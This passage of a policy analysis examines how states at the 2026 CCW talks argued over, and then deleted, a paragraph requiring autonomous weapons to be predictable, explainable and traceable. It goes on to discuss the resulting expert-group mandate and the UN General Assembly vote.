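Britain made the most specific objection to the paragraph on predictability. It said "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, although they are widely used technical terms. It proposed amending the paragraph rather than deleting it, by putting "sufficiently" before "predictable" and requiring a system's outputs to be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use.

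A new instrument can define its terms, so the fact that a term is new to IHL is a weak reason to leave it out. In den Bosch proposed definitions on 3 September, but states had little more than a day to examine them. Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, had a more useful response. It argued that predictability is already implicit in IHL, since nobody can take precautions or judge proportionality without foreseeing an attack's effects. It proposed spreading the substance of the four terms across the text instead of listing them as labels. For traceability, it suggested that states keep records, such as operational logs, sufficient to review how a weapon functioned. This would be easier to check than a requirement that weapons be "traceable", and it would avoid the argument over what that word means.

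On 3 September the United States delegate said the text should state legal principles correctly and identify anything that was not law. He added that states are parties to different treaties. This concern applies to any sentence that presents predictability as an existing duty, but it would not prevent states from creating a new one. The United States has resisted new binding rules, and at the preparatory meeting it asked for more time, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

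Russia rejects new rules more openly. It told the same meeting that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also thinks autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. Some of them may, but that is not a reason to oppose requiring evidence that a particular weapon does.

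Turkey joined the consensus on conditions it read into the record. The elements were to create no new obligations, and "must" in the text would bind each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. This matters particularly for legal reviews, because Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I. Turkey also said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty or require anyone to share source code or training data. A duty to keep records for a state's own investigators would be compatible with that last condition, though a duty to explain weapons to outsiders might not be.

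Supporters of a treaty replied that states had talked for long enough. Austria said another mandate for discussion would settle nothing, and warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. Panama doubted the value of a group that would repeat ten years of debate, and proposed cutting its meetings to five days if it had no mandate to negotiate. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. Such a combination might suit predictability, because the prohibition on unanticipated effects could be binding while guidance on testing changed with the technology.

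### Does the deletion change any legal duty?

Strictly speaking, removing a paragraph from the group's report does not change IHL, because the report only makes recommendations. Commanders keep the same duties to verify targets and to weigh the expected harm to civilians. The ICRC told the group that a user's duty to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects comes from existing law. The prohibition based on results also probably stayed in the report, since Turkey was still citing the paragraph containing it hours before the adoption, and France afterwards credited the report with clear prohibitions.

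Keeping the four terms would not have bound anyone either, at least for now. Under Turkey's reservations, the terms would only have restated whatever duties Turkey already had.

The deletion does remove a possible starting point for new duties that would have applied mostly before an attack. In the same week, In den Bosch dropped a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He said that some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Human Rights Watch adds that references to design and development were also removed. Together these changes shift the text's focus towards the moment of use, when the commander is least able to discover what is wrong with a classifier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I still requires its parties to review new weapons, but it does not require them to keep the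 frame on which a munition fired.

A government defending an opaque weapon might also argue, unconvincingly, that states considered a requirement of predictability and rejected it. Britain wanted to improve the paragraph rather than drop the idea, and other states accepted the final text to preserve consensus. Panama and Turkey, which disagree about a treaty, both said on the record that the elements do not change existing obligations. Governments could still make the argument, but a clear sentence in the next text would settle the question.

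### The Review Conference and the UN vote

The CCW's members took up the report at their Review Conference in November 2026. Anews reported that they gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of one was "still open". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

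The mandate is stronger than the previous one, which required only elements, but it postpones resolving the main disagreement. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them belong to the CCW, about 55% of its 128 members, but under the consensus rule one objection is enough to stop them.

Support looks much wider at the UN General Assembly, though not necessarily for a binding treaty, let alone one that requires predictability. In October the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call by 163 of the 193 member states to negotiate an instrument. "An instrument" could be a political declaration, and Human Rights Watch's count includes fewer than half as many states.

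Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the CCW so that neither Russia nor Turkey could block them. Russia says that using another forum would be counterproductive. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned against leaving the CCW, because its members include states with very different military capabilities. A treaty without the main producers of autonomous weapons could still set a standard, but it would not oblige those producers to test a classifier or keep a log.

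The CCW's expert group could try replacing the four disputed words with specific duties: test the weapon on the civilian objects it is most likely to mistake for targets, keep records of each strike, and review any change to target recognition before using it. This would answer Britain's complaint about undefined terms and much of the American concern about presenting new rules as existing ones. It would not satisfy Russia, which objects to additional restrictions however precisely they are worded.
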